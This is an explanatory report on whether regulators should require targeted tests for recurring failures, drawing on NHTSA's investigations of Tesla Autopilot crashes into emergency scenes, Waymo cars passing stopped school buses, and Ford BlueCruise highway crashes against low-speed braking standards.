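# Should regulators require tests for failures they already know recur?

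## What does it mean to require a test for a known failure?

Safety regulators collect accident reports, and over time they find that some describe the same failure. A regulator can order the manufacturer to repair the affected products. It can also require every later product to pass a test for that failure. Whether regulators should require such tests has long been a question for cars and aircraft, and has recently become one for artificial intelligence.

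For example, between January 2018 and January 2022, Tesla cars running Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, struck vehicles stopped at emergency scenes or roadworks on US highways at least sixteen times. The count comes from *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, explained why it was taking its investigation further. Anyone who read it would know to check whether the next model brakes for a vehicle stopped in its lane. Yet no federal standard requires this of a new model launched in the United States in December 2026. The existing brake standard covers how quickly a car stops once its brakes are on. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review of the year's rules by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA considers whether a driverless car applies its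 brakes at the right moment "an independent question".

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets requirements for systems that brake by themselves when they detect an imminent crash. But it covers only cars built from September 2029.

### The terms

A *failure category* is a group of failures that share a situation and a mechanism. For example, a car using driver assistance might hit a fire truck standing in a highway lane while its crew works at an earlier crash. The situation is a stationary vehicle in the path of a car travelling at speed. The mechanism is that neither the assistance system nor the driver, who may have stopped paying attention, brakes in time. A crash into the same truck caused by a burst brake line belongs in another category. Deciding where one category ends and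 another begins takes judgement. NHTSA removed a crash in Laguna Beach from its list because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on, but it kept crashes into the cushioned trucks that shield road crews.

A *targeted test* checks whether a product still fails in one named category. For example, engineers put a dummy vehicle in a lane on a test track, drive the car at it and see whether the car stops. A *general test* samples ordinary or varied use without aiming at any one category, such as several thousand miles on public roads or a large mixed set of simulated trips. Whether a general test includes a stopped emergency vehicle depends on *exposure*, which is how often the product meets that situation in use. If a car came upon one in its lane once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure), about one in ten 10,000-mile road trials would include such an encounter.

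Crash records alone also can't show how often a system fails. NHTSA estimated that its investigation covered 830,000 Teslas. There were sixteen crashes among them, but nobody counted the times a Tesla came up behind a fire truck and stopped.

Autopilot is a *Level 2 system*: it steers and controls speed while the human driver must keep watching the road. Driverless systems, which NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* calls automated driving systems, are designed to do all of the driving within set conditions, without a driver's involvement. A Level 2 car hits the fire truck only if both the system and the driver fail to detect it, and a track test with an alert professional at the wheel reproduces only the system's failure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but writes no rules, reported in March 2026 on two fatal Level 2 crashes. It blamed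 the drivers' overreliance on the automation, Covington notes, but still recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2 cars.

In AI, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and an *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation can be targeted or general in the same sense as a car test.

### From crash report to required test

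The path to a required test starts with crash reports. NHTSA first issued its crash-reporting order in 2021. Under the current terms, named companies must report a crash if a Level 2 system was running within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Many crashes can still go unreported. Some Level 2 cars record and transmit little data, so a maker may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA warns that a maker with good data links may report more crashes than a rival because it learns of more. The order does not cover near misses, which NHTSA declined to include because they would add to the reporting burden (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

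Next, someone sorts the reports into categories. A category as narrow as "vehicles with flashing lights" will lead to a test that misses a broken-down van, while one that includes every rear-end crash is too broad for a single test to cover. Outsiders have trouble checking the sorting because companies may claim confidentiality for the written account of what happened. Consumer Reports objected to this practice in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

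Engineers then write the test. US law requires each vehicle standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, as NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) explains to new carmakers. To keep a test objective, engineers tend to choose simple conditions that any laboratory can repeat. In the emergency-braking standard's stopped-vehicle test, the target stands squarely in a straight path and faces the same way as the approaching car, in daylight, on a dry road. The test doesn't cover a fire truck parked at an angle across two lanes at night. The risk is a *narrow fix*, a change that passes the test but leaves the failure in place when conditions differ slightly.

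Requiring a test also means setting a pass mark. Under the standard, when the driver does nothing, the car must avoid touching the stopped vehicle at any test speed from 10 to 80 km/h (about 6 to 50 mph). The standard also limits false alarms. When the car approaches a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches, it must not add 0.25 g or more of braking (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to whatever the driver's own braking produces. Without such a limit, a car that braked at everything could pass. A pass mark that is too low lets through cars that still fail, while one that current engineering can't meet may lead to delay.

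No one has to run a test for a known failure until the law requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes three ways a US vehicle rule can begin: NHTSA acts on its own initiative, Congress orders it to act, or an outsider petitions for a rule. A crash investigation may lead NHTSA to begin, but even extensive evidence does not by itself compel it to, which is a large part of why the next model can go on sale untested. Once the process begins, NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes public comments, perhaps publishes a second proposal, and then issues a final rule with a starting date.

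The usual problem at this stage is delay. Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had issued six of them, all late. Compliance dates can also be pushed back after a rule is finished. NHTSA has proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal was open to comment, although the headline of the agency's 24 November 2026 press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the change as settled. NHTSA's reason was that model year 2025 cars, in preliminary tests, had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called this "an unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted by Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency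 Braking Tech in New Cars*. The test results are a reason to doubt that makers can comply by 2029, but also evidence that new cars still have the weakness that the standard addresses.

Finally, regulators revise tests or drop them. In June 2026 NHTSA published 14 rules that removed obsolete text from its regulations, including parts of the roof-crush standard, after updated standards had replaced it. Removing such text does no obvious harm. Deciding whether to drop a test still in force is harder when the failure has become rare, because the test may be what keeps it rare.

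### Recalls, standards, ratings and reporting duties

A required test for new cars is part of a standard. Regulators have other tools for a known failure, and these can be mistaken for required tests.

| Instrument | Products it reaches | When it takes effect | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | One maker's products already sold | Usually after harm | Notify owners and provide a remedy |
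| Standard | Every new product of the kind | Before sale | Meet the pass mark |
| Consumer rating | Models that the raters assess | Around or after launch | Nothing; a good result helps sales |
| Reporting duty | Products in use | After a crash | Send in data |

The Tesla investigation was heading toward a decision on a recall. In June 2022 it became an engineering analysis, which CBS News' *Tesla cars involved in 16 crashes with emergency vehicles, regulators say* describes as the final stage of an NHTSA investigation. A recall can fix many cars at once, but only one company's. If a rival's system also fails to detect a fire truck, the rival gets no recall order until someone finds a defect in its products too.

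Ratings apply across companies but are not binding. NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program tests new models and publishes the results for buyers, and in May 2026 the agency proposed adding automatic braking in reverse to the technologies the programme recommends. A maker whose car does badly loses a selling point but can still sell the car. Companies can stay out of voluntary schemes altogether. NHTSA withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme for automated vehicles in June 2026, citing industry comments suggesting that hardly anyone would have taken part, according to Covington.

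NHTSA describes the reporting order as "an early-warning mechanism" and says its Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. The reports are useful, but companies need not disclose how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so the crash counts cannot be converted into crash rates. Reporting crashes promptly also does not correct the fault that makes a car hit fire trucks.

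### Who checks, and when

"Required" means different things in different industries. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and are legally expected to use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale, but says it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. In a notice (NHTSA, 2020), it restated its position that the procedures written into the standards apply to those tests. Strictly speaking, a US vehicle standard therefore obliges a carmaker to sell cars that would pass the agency's test, but not to run that test before selling them. A maker whose vehicles do not comply must notify owners and provide a remedy, and may face civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation, according to NHTSA.

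Aviation works the other way round. Anyone who wants to sell a new type of aircraft applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* places the certificate at the end of a five-phase procedure. Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the applicant must show compliance with all applicable requirements and tell the FAA how it did so. The certificate covers the *type design*, the approved design that all aircraft of one model share. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, if an unsafe condition is found later and is likely to exist in other aircraft of that design, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or limit use.

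A targeted test has more force under prior approval, because a design that fails it should never reach the public. But the regulator needs enough staff to review the designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, NHTSA had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. An agency of that size, already late with many of its rules, could not easily approve every new car as well. Under self-certification, manufacturers do this work, but the regulator may learn that a car fails only if it happens to pick that model to test.

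### The question

The question is when the law should require a targeted test for a category of failure that experience has already shown to recur. A single freak crash does not qualify, and neither does a danger that experts foresee but nobody has yet seen happen. The case for testing for such a danger would have to rest on something other than a record of past failures.

Even a useful test should be compulsory only if it is worth more than the other work its engineers, track time and agency staff could do. General testing might turn up failures that no crash file contains. Better crash reporting that includes miles driven would show whether crashes into fire trucks are common or just get more attention. Liability, the duty to pay for harm when a court finds a company responsible, gives a maker reason to fix the problem by whatever means it finds cheapest, but the maker pays only after someone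 is hurt. The regulator could also ask for a safety case, a developer's written argument, with evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The carmaker would have to explain how its system copes with a fire truck in the lane, including at night and at an angle, and the regulator would need staff who can judge the explanation.

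## What did the investigations of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles find?

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of these crashes, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021. It began with eleven Tesla crashes, all at scenes where police, firefighters or other first responders were working. Over the next month NHTSA wrote to Tesla and twelve other carmakers, asking for crash records and details of their Level 2 systems. In October it also asked Tesla about software updates that were meant to help its cars detect emergency lights in low light but were not part of a recall.

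In June 2022 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It had found six more crashes and dropped the one in Laguna Beach, bringing the total to sixteen. It counted fifteen injuries and one death.

### The seconds before impact

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intends Autopilot to be used. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds before the collision, long enough for a car at 65 mph to travel about 230 metres. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than one second before impact, which left the driver no useful time to take over. The forward collision warning came on just before impact in most of the crashes. Automatic emergency braking activated in about half of them, but too late or too weakly to prevent contact.

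In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though all had their hands on the wheel. Only two had received an attention alert in the final five minutes, and four had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. Most of these drivers were doing what Tesla required of them, as measured by the car.

That shifted NHTSA's investigation to whether Autopilot was making drivers worse at supervising it. If the drivers had ignored repeated warnings, the crashes might have been seen as plain misuse. NHTSA took the position that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the maker could have foreseen it from the way the system works.

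Sixteen crashes is a small sample, and the agency did not say how many had usable video. But they only need to support the modest claim that a driver who was watching the road would usually have had time to brake, and eight seconds is ample.

### From emergency scenes to inattentive drivers

NHTSA's engineering analysis, which closed in April 2024, covered far more than crashes at emergency scenes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators began with 956 crashes, up to the end of August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly on. They examined camera video, data recorders and car logs for 446 of them. The other 510 were reported through the crash-reporting order during the final year, and for those investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only some.

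The investigators set aside 489 crashes, slightly more than half, because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). The figures in the published table imply that 75 of these crashes involved Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a trial version of Tesla's more ambitious assistance system. One of the 75 was fatal.

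That left 467 crashes. In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road, and in 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering accidentally. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. This frontal group includes the emergency-scene crashes and all thirteen fatal crashes among the 467, which killed fourteen people. NHTSA also reported 49 injuries in frontal crashes, but its table counts injuries only for the earlier batch, so the true number is probably higher.

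For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In a related check of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. People reviewing a video know a crash is coming, so they may judge a hazard visible somewhat earlier than a driver would, but this is unlikely to account for a full five or ten seconds.

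NHTSA acknowledged gaps in the data on how often such crashes happen. Tesla mostly receives crash data only when an air bag or similar device deploys, and in 2021 air bags deployed in just 18 percent of crashes reported to police. Tesla also receives no data if the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna. Because carmakers also differ in how they learn of crashes, NHTSA said it had not relied on a simple comparison of crash rates. It based its case on the circumstances of individual crashes and its own comparison of how the systems work.

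NHTSA found from that comparison that Tesla was "an industry outlier". When a driver nudged the wheel, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tried let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests nobody needs to supervise. It concluded that the system did a lot of the driving but checked too weakly that the driver was paying attention.

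So the official description of the problem changed twice in under three years.

| Date | Step | The problem under investigation | Crashes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Preliminary evaluation PE21-020 | Collisions at emergency scenes | 11 |
| June 2022 | Engineering analysis EA22-002 opens | Collisions at emergency scenes and roadworks, and how well drivers supervise Autopilot | 16 |
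| April 2024 | EA22-002 closes | Controls too weak to keep drivers engaged | 467 |
| April 2024 | Recall query RQ24009 | Whether the recall's new alerts and controls are adequate | 20 since the recall |

Widening the category from emergency scenes to anything in the car's path was sound. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across the road. No emergency vehicles were involved, but as in the crashes at emergency scenes, neither the system nor the driver reacted in time to a large object that an attentive driver could have seen.

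Grouping the crashes by driver inattention instead of by obstacle is harder to defend if the aim is to design a test. The final category described only the driver's failure. A skid on a wet road and a collision with a fire truck may both involve a driver who has stopped concentrating, but the car fails in different ways. According to NHTSA, a frontal crash happens when a disengaged driver meets a hazard that Autopilot can't detect or respond to. A regulator could therefore test whether the car keeps its driver attentive or whether it detects the obstacle, but would learn little about one from a good result on the other.

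### What the recall changed

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car the company had sold in the United States with Autopilot's steering feature. The defect, in Tesla's words, was that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The repair was an over-the-air software update. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, made Autopilot simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when drivers used Autopilot away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autopilot. Cars built from 7 December came with the same software.

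In the recall, Tesla listed no change to how Autopilot detects a stopped vehicle and made no commitment to test detection. NHTSA had asked carmakers how their systems detect first responder scenes and had compared how the systems respond to objects. But NHTSA and Tesla had described the defect as weak driver controls, so the obvious repair was to strengthen them.

Tesla did not concur with the agency's analysis. In its recall report, which NHTSA published with the investigation papers, Tesla said it was recalling the cars voluntarily, "in the interest of resolving" the inquiry. It said the driver is the operator of the car and is responsible for keeping hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and for intervening when necessary. That fairly describes how a Level 2 system is supposed to work, but it is a weaker answer to the emergency-scene crashes, because the drivers in the eleven that NHTSA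 could examine closely did have their hands on the wheel.

### The recall query

The agency closed the engineering analysis on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day to find out whether the repair was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that the agency had identified twenty crashes of cars with the new software. The agency was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates, outside the recall, that seemed to address the same problems. The query covered the Cybertruck as well, which Tesla's recall report did not list.

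The twenty crashes establish that the failure persisted after the update, but they are not enough to tell whether it became rarer. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes in the same three groups in the last year of its earlier review, so twenty in a little over four months might be an improvement. However, the agency did not present the figures as comparable, and Tesla was still updating cars during those months. NHTSA also did not say how many of the twenty cars had hit something in their lane.

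The agency had run its own preliminary tests of repaired cars. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), it found no difference between when driver warnings began before and after the update when the camera was obscured. The update may have done more when the camera had a clear view. Still, this targeted test of the repair quickly produced a useful result. By then Tesla had sent the update to about 1.8 million cars.

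NHTSA followed up with an 18-page letter to Tesla on 6 May 2024. Its questions, described in Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall*, included how Tesla had developed the repair, how it had verified that the repair worked and whether it had drawn on research into human behaviour. If NHTSA had required a test, it would have had some of these answers before the update went out.

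More than two years later, NHTSA has not published an outcome. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a list compiled from the agency's data, still showed RQ24009 as open in April 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced its closure since. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the update works.

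In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a separate inquiry into how FSD, the newer system, performs when glare, fog or something similar impairs its cameras. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA (2026) found additional crashes in which FSD had not detected that its view had deteriorated, or had warned the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The vehicles ahead were not necessarily stationary, so these crashes may not belong in the same category as the fire-truck crashes, but they suggest that a test on a clear day would leave out conditions that matter.

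### Driverless cars and first responders

If a driverless car enters an emergency scene, the fault lies with its software or with the company staff who assist it remotely. Better dashboard alerts will not help, because there is no inattentive driver to warn.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases".

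The point about edge cases matters because rarity is a common reason for not testing something. If a fleet routinely encounters emergency scenes, its developer has less excuse for not having tested its cars in them. But Morrison didn't say how many incidents there had been, or how often driverless cars encounter such scenes and handle them properly. The letter is good evidence that the regulator considers the failure recurrent, but it gives little indication of how common the failure is.

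Failures around emergency vehicles are of more than one kind. A car that drives past cones into a fire scene has failed to recognise the scene. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may have recognised it but stopped in a bad place. These failures need at least two tests, because a car that stopped whenever it detected flashing lights could pass a test of recognition and still do badly on a test of where it stops.

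Morrison told developers to concentrate their resources on the problem and to present their solutions at meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July, but he did not ask for a test. He also said the agency would continue to use its enforcement powers against developers who did not address significant safety concerns. Fischer (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a review of the summer's policy, that the letter named no company and set no performance standard. There seems to be no public account of what the developers proposed at the meetings, or of anything NHTSA required of them afterwards.

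A package of measures followed on 30 July, mainly intended to speed up deployment. It allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It also included a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop a national performance standard for automated vehicles, and a call for comments on new federal guidance, including on interactions with emergency responders. NHTSA had already announced work on such standards alongside the July letter, in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. A standard could eventually contain a test for emergency scenes, while guidance would leave companies free to decide whether to run one.

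City transport officials were still submitting recommendations in September, with NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

A bill in Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would go further by giving NHTSA two years to issue minimum performance standards for how automated vehicles support responders. According to Fischer, it would also require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and let authorities order driverless cars to avoid an area, with two minutes to comply. These last provisions address the failure without testing detection. If a fire chief can close a street to robotaxis in two minutes, it matters less whether they recognise a hose. But the order would not help the first crew to arrive, because they would not have had time to send it.

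### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, went through a similar sequence with school buses, and the public record of the fault is more detailed. Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a bus as children got off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it highly likely that there had been other incidents.

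Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of twelve traffic citations and no collisions.

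An update introduced this fault in cars that already had the features involved. If Waymo had passed a school-bus test in the spring, the result would have been out of date by the autumn. Because the software keeps changing, a required test would have to apply to each release, or at least to each one that affects the behaviour being tested. The test would also need to be realistic. A car facing a parked bus on an empty track might never calculate that it was in the way, and so might pass the test.

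Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November. It reported that the fix had passed validation but did not describe the tests. On 10 December it filed a recall covering the 3,067 affected vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

In a letter of 20 November, quoted in Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, the Austin school district counted five incidents after Waymo had told it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout only began that day. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the district's request and whether it planned a recall. When Waymo announced the recall, it said it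 believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The district had documented 19 violations when it asked for the halt, and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The five new violations came over about eight weeks that included the winter holidays. That is slower than the 1.5 a week the district had complained of in November, but still too many for a fault the company considered fixed.

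One of the later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was loading students, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

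This failure occurred in the same situation as the one in the recall, but through a new mechanism, so it belongs in a separate category. Waymo's fix had stopped the software from putting the bus's convenience first, but it could not prevent a remote assistant from misreading a picture. A track test would also have missed this failure unless the engineers had included the remote assistants and given them the same kind of view and the same time to answer.

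NHTSA reopened the question on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency is treating the total as confidential.

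The two periods are too unequal in length for "a majority" to show whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the new query. Even a fix that prevented most violations could leave more of them in the longer period. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in each period, and it has not published those figures. The later incidents do show that the cars kept passing stopped buses after the company had declared the problem solved. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a student was crossing the street during one of the Austin incidents.

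Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If so, the failure may now be rare, although schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the car and the police to act on the recording. The query is still at an early stage, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed.

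## Which tests for stopped vehicles exist, and what have they missed?

Three organisations have tested for about a decade whether cars brake for a stopped vehicle: NHTSA, through its New Car Assessment Program; the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund; and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP). Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E did well with all three. In early 2024, two of these cars hit stationary vehicles on US highways eight days apart, at about 75 and 72 mph. Neither car braked, and three people died.

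Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes the data investigators recovered, which help explain how a car can pass a stopped-vehicle test and still fail on the road.

### Why stopped vehicles are hard to detect

Car radar is good at measuring how fast something is moving relative to the car, which makes a moving vehicle easy to separate from its surroundings. A stopped vehicle is harder to pick out because bridges, overpasses and road signs also reflect radar, and to a car doing 70 mph all of them approach at 70 mph. A car that braked for every stationary reflection would also brake for signs and overpasses that aren't in its way.

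Carmakers therefore tend to discount a stationary object that only the radar has detected, and look for confirmation from a camera. The Mach-E's software combines data from the two and gives each detection a confidence level from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking requires a level of 5. The collision warning has no such threshold, because a false warning does less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop with a truck close behind.

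Designers have good reason to fear false braking, because cars pass far more bridges and signs than stopped vehicles. Suppose a car passes 1,000 bridges and signs for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and its software mistakes one of those 1,000 for an obstacle (both figures are invented). Half of its emergency stops would be unnecessary, even if it never missed a real obstacle.

Ford went further with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the car ahead. Above 65 mph, it does not slow down at all for stationary vehicles, meaning vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, such as a fire truck that parked before the car came into range. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms and sudden braking in traffic, and that the software is more likely to select the wrong object at long range.

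Hands-free BlueCruise works up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the car steered itself, but its cruise control was designed not to respond to vehicles already stopped in the lane, so only emergency braking was left to stop the car. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

### What the two cars recorded

The Philadelphia crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024, on a gentle curve in a roadworks zone. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford's BlueCruise module kept data from the last two seconds before impact, at five readings a second.

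Two seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and off to the right. The NTSB thinks this was a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. In the readings from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the module recorded no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, with the Elantra about 15 metres away, it registered a stationary vehicle at confidence level 0. It did not request braking, and it requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

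The camera system never identified a threat, so investigators concluded that the late detection most likely came from the radar. But one second before impact, the same camera saved an image of only 120 by 160 pixels in which a person can make out a vehicle in the lane about 100 feet ahead and what looks like somebody standing next to it.

A lower confidence threshold would not have saved anyone at that point, because braking from 0.4 seconds out would only have cut the impact speed from 72 mph to about 66. Full braking at 1 g takes about 22 mph off a car's speed every second, and brakes need perhaps 0.2 seconds to reach full force. The more serious failure was that the system hadn't detected the Elantra earlier.

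Other factors may also have contributed to the crash. The Ford's driver was going 27 mph over the speed limit, had an estimated blood alcohol level of around twice the legal limit and was probably using her phone. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until late, but the investigators had only two seconds of data and could not tell.

The San Antonio crash was simpler. The road was straight and lit, and a Honda CR-V stood in the centre lane, probably with at least some of its rear lights on. A driver had a clear view of it for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Ford's driver was looking for directions to a charging station and looked at the road for about one of the last five seconds. Investigators ruled out that a vehicle in front had moved aside and suddenly revealed the Honda. Apart from the speed and the darkness, this is close to the scene that engineers set up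 on a test track. The BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda.

Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they did not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. But the owner's manual says that the braking system detects moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, though it warns that performance may suffer at night.

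### Passing at 25 mph and failing at 75

The Mach-E had done well in tests run at much lower speeds than the crashes. When Ford built these cars, NHTSA's rating programme and IIHS both tested braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph. NHTSA tested the collision warning at up to 45 mph. Euro NCAP tested at up to about 50 mph.

At higher speeds, the sensors have to detect obstacles from farther away. The last column of this table gives the distance a car needs to stop, assuming braking at 1 g on a dry, level road and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up, as the NTSB does in one of its calculations. For the car to avoid an obstacle, the system has to confirm it while it is at least that far away.

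| Test or crash | Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA rating and IIHS braking tests when the cars were built | 25 mph | 28 feet |
| IIHS test since April 2025 | 43 mph | 74 feet |
| Euro NCAP test | 50 mph | 98 feet |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph | 194 feet |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph | 210 feet |

To pass the test at 25 mph, the Mach-E had to identify a car-shaped object with certainty from 28 feet away. To avoid the Honda, it would have had to do the same from more than seven times that distance, in the dark. The test used the right scenario, a stopped vehicle in the lane ahead, but its parameters were wrong for a highway.

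The slow tests are still useful, since many rear-end crashes happen in town traffic and the NTSB cites several studies in which automatic braking reduced crashes. But a low-speed rear-end crash and a 75 mph collision probably belong in separate failure categories, and a test for one is weak evidence about the other. The camera works well at the range where the low-speed crash happens, but at the range where the 75 mph collision happens, the software's detections are uncertain or Ford has programmed it not to respond.

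The NTSB relied on existing test results and did not run track tests to find the speed at which a Mach-E's braking stops working. It concluded that at the posted limit of 45 mph, the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or to reduce the impact. So there is still no public measurement of how this model performs between 50 and 75 mph, the range in which a hands-free highway system mostly operates.

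### Two requests from the safety board

In 2015, long before these crashes, the NTSB asked NHTSA in recommendation H-15-4 to test collision avoidance systems under conditions that reflect real crashes. Those conditions include high speeds and large differences in speed between the two vehicles, neither of which a 25 mph test covers.

In March 2018, a Tesla running Autopilot hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The second request came in 2020, when the NTSB asked NHTSA to extend its rating tests to common highway obstacles, including traffic safety hardware and vehicles seen from the side (recommendation H-20-1). A system that recognises only the shape of a car's back would do badly on such tests.

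NHTSA has partly met the first request. Its 2020 research suggested that testing at higher speeds was practicable, and it used that research to support the rule it proposed in June 2023. The second request has affected the rule much less, as the list of what the rule leaves out shows.

### What Standard 127 requires

In November 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to set minimum performance standards for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in response in May 2024. The standard applies to new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds, and NHTSA expects it to save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

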